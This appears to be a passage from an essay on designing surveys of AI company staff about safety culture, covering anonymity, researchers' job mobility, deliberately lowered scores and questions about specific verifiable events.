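All of this may exaggerate the danger. AI staff criticise their employers in public unusually often, and people who will argue with a company on social media may not be afraid to criticise it in a confidential questionnaire. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. When Anthropic limited what its Claude Fable 5 model would do for AI researchers in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that former employees joined the criticism, including Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist.

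But the critics Fortune described had already left, and the four signers of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. These examples suggest that current staff are willing to speak when nobody can identify them, so a survey is more likely to get candid answers if staff trust it to keep them anonymous.

AI researchers can also find other jobs more easily than most people. A good researcher may have several companies trying to hire her, while a nurse may have only one hospital within reach, so the researcher has less to lose if her managers find out how she answered. This is less true of researchers whose visas depend on their employer or who hold shares they can't yet sell, and it isn't true of a safety specialist who believes she can do good only in her present job.

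Some staff might deliberately lower the score. An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to tick "strongly disagree" if a low score would slow her company, even if her manager has always listened to her.

Asking about specific events would help with this too. Employees can easily exaggerate their distrust of the leadership, but it is harder to invent a meeting at which a manager overruled a safety team, especially if an evaluator inside the company can check the minutes.
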